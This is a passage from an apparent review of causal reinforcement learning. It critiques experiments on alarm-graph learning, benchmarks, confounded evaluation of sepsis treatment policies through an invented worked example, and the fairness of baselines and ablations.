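| The same graph after learning with PPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
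| Random graph after learning with PPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The observations alone recovered about 51 of the 94 arrows. After the agent had acted, the method had found about 78, along with about 13 false ones. It did equally well when it started from a random graph, so the result comes from the agent's interventions and not from a good first guess. (The paper gives the random graph a precision and recall of 0.13 but an F1 of 0.19, which is impossible, because F1 equals precision and recall when those two are equal.)

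This is good evidence that the method can learn a graph when its assumptions hold. In the simulator, every action changes a single known variable and no hidden cause affects several alarms, as Cai and colleagues assume. The simulator also generates alarms with the same kind of statistical model that produced the initial graph from observations, but the success of the random start suggests that this advantage didn't matter much.

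The evidence that the graph improves decisions is weaker. PPO and two forms of Q-learning collected more reward, took fewer steps and left fewer alarms when they used the causal method. But the ordinary versions chose among all 900 actions, while the causal versions chose from a short list that also excluded inactive alarms. A simple rule against clearing inactive alarms would reduce the number of actions without any knowledge of causes, and Cai and colleagues did not test one. They also didn't compare the updated graph with a fixed one, which would have shown how much the improvement from 0.64 to 0.84 helped the agents' decisions.

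Their theorem about performance doesn't settle this either. It gives an upper bound on how much return the agent can lose by using an incorrect graph. With their discount factor of 0.99, that bound is at least 10,000 times the largest possible reward. The total return can't exceed 100 times that reward, so the bound would hold however badly the agent performed.

### The shortage of common benchmarks

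Cai and colleagues say they built their own simulator because no public benchmark allowed direct interventions on the state. In *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had already named benchmarks as a priority for the field. More than two years later, da Costa Cunha and colleagues still described the lack of standard benchmarks as a limitation and said most researchers used their own measures or modified existing tasks.

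*Trivium* (2026) reports a search for a benchmark suited to agents that learn about causes over many episodes. The requirements were that

- the agent can set variables directly
- a lasting record keeps each intervention, its outcome and the supposed reason for it
- the experimenter can change the environment at chosen times
- the experimenter can choose the number of confounders.

The candidates included small grid worlds, confounded versions of the cart-and-pole task and datasets from work on confounded records, but none met all four requirements. Most involve a single episode or a fixed set of records, so an agent cannot build up knowledge through experiments. This also makes it hard to test whether a language-model agent can find causes by experimenting. Lampinen and colleagues, for instance, tested a language model with prompts that already demonstrated the strategy.

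*Trivium* therefore introduces a small benchmark, CausalBench-Seq, in which the causal graph changes at known times. The paper reports that the agent it tested did not fully implement the proposed design, including the part meant to detect changes in the graph, so the agent's scores are weaker evidence about the design. Methods in this field are also hard to compare because new ones, like this one, are often tested on new benchmarks that no other method has been run on.

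### Evaluating a treatment policy from medical records

Medical records contain real confounding that nobody has tailored to suit a method. But nobody can run a new treatment policy on patients who have already been treated, so researchers usually estimate how well it would have done. The usual estimators assume that the records include every common cause of treatment and outcome. If they don't, the same confounding can bias both the learned policy and its evaluation.

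Suppose a hospital treats patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Half of them are severely ill, but the records don't show which. The doctors can tell by looking, and they give a drug mostly to the severe cases. The drug raises every patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points.

| Patients | Share who get the drug | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
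| Severe | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Mild | 20% | 90% | 80% |

In the records, 58% of treated patients survive (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%), compared with 72% of untreated patients (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 80%). A learner given only treatment and survival data will estimate that the drug reduces survival and recommend never giving it.

The standard evaluation weights each patient by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the doctors'. The doctors treat half of all patients, so this is 0 for a treated patient and 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 for an untreated one. The estimated survival rate is

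1/2 × 2 × 72% = 72%

Under the doctors, 65% of patients survive, so the new policy appears to save seven more patients in every hundred. But without the drug, (40% + 80%) ÷ 2 = 60% would survive, so five more patients in every hundred would die under the policy than under the doctors. The evaluation agrees with the learner because both used the same biased comparison. Records from another hospital would give the same result if its doctors also treated the sickest patients most often.

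The AI Clinician, a 2018 program by Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues, is the best-known treatment policy for sepsis learned from patient records. It recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The team trained it on one hospital's records and evaluated it on records from many others. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses it recommended.

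Omer Gottesman and colleagues warned in 2018 that confounders can make such comparisons misleading. In the invented hospital, for example, a program that always recommends no drug agrees with the doctors about the untreated patients, 72% of whom survive, and disagrees about the treated patients, 58% of whom survive. The program looks good because the doctors withhold the drug mostly from patients who are less ill. Agreement with survivors' doctors is therefore weak evidence that the AI Clinician's recommendations were good. They weren't necessarily bad, though, since its records contained many measurements of how ill each patient was.

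Long treatments also make the weighted estimate depend on few patients. If a program gives one definite recommendation at each step, the estimate uses only patients whose doctors followed every recommendation. If doctors follow the recommendation half the time, independently at each step, only about 10 patients in 10,000 remain after ten decisions. A few unusual patients can then determine the result, even if the records contain every confounder.

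Sensitivity analysis can show how fragile an estimate is. For the invented hospital, Kallus and Zhou's limit on confounding gives a lowest survival rate of

0.36 × (1 + 1/Γ)

for the policy of never giving the drug. This stays above the doctors' 65% only while Γ is below about 1.24. In other words, the apparent benefit could disappear if the hidden severity changed the odds of treatment by a quarter. In the example, it changes them by a factor of four.

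Researchers can also test an evaluation method on simulated patients, because they know how each policy would turn out. Namkoong and colleagues used a simulator for their sepsis tests. But the designer of a simulator also chooses how strong the confounding is, which can't be learned from the real records. A randomised trial would avoid this problem, at least for decisions that doctors are willing to randomise.

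### Baselines, ablations and scale

The most common weakness in the field's experiments is that the causal method has information that the methods it is compared with lack, such as the taxi's movements in Maran and colleagues' grid world or the restartable simulator in Li and colleagues' credit experiments. The results still show that the information is valuable, but measuring the value of the causal method itself requires giving the same information to an ordinary algorithm.

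The advantage of causal methods has often shrunk when researchers compared them with better-equipped ordinary algorithms. It shrank in the casino test when an ordinary algorithm could see the gambler's inclination, and it disappeared for some of the robots with missing sensors when an ordinary algorithm had a memory.

Some studies isolate the causal part convincingly, by removing one part of the method at a time. Pan and Schölkopf tested their method with and without the correction for luck, and Li and colleagues tested their replay memory without the causal credits. In the study by Li and colleagues, the credits failed without the memory, which shows that a causal component can depend on an ordinary one.

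The tests can fairly be criticized for using mostly problems designed to suit the methods. They need problems with confounding to show whether a method removes it, but they should also include problems with little or none. A user who doesn't know how strong the confounding is needs to know how much performance the method loses in those cases. In Li and colleagues' empty maze, where confounding did little harm, shaping worked better with an ordinary offline method than with the causal one. Juliani and colleagues likewise found that their method worked better when confounding strongly affected the reward, and they leave weaker confounding for future work.

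Many of the clearest results come from problems with few variables. Cai and colleagues' alarm system has 1,800 state variables, but the graph their method learns connects only 18 alarm types. Larger tests include Atari games with gaze data and a real robot arm that learned from marked objects, but in those, people showed the system what mattered, so it didn't have to discover the causal variables itself. Juliani and colleagues leave learning from images to future work.

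Briglia has built agents that use a causal model to predict the reward of each action and rule out bad actions. These agents learned faster and explored more safely than ordinary ones. Computation is one obstacle to larger tests, because existing software for explicit causal models handles large problems and continuous data poorly. Briglia is developing a faster alternative.

Briglia also tried the method with several agents, each of which learned a causal model from its own experience. The method helped when the agents' goals only partly overlapped, but it helped less in tasks that required close cooperation. In those tasks, the result of one agent's action depends heavily on what the others do, and the separate causal models left out that influence.
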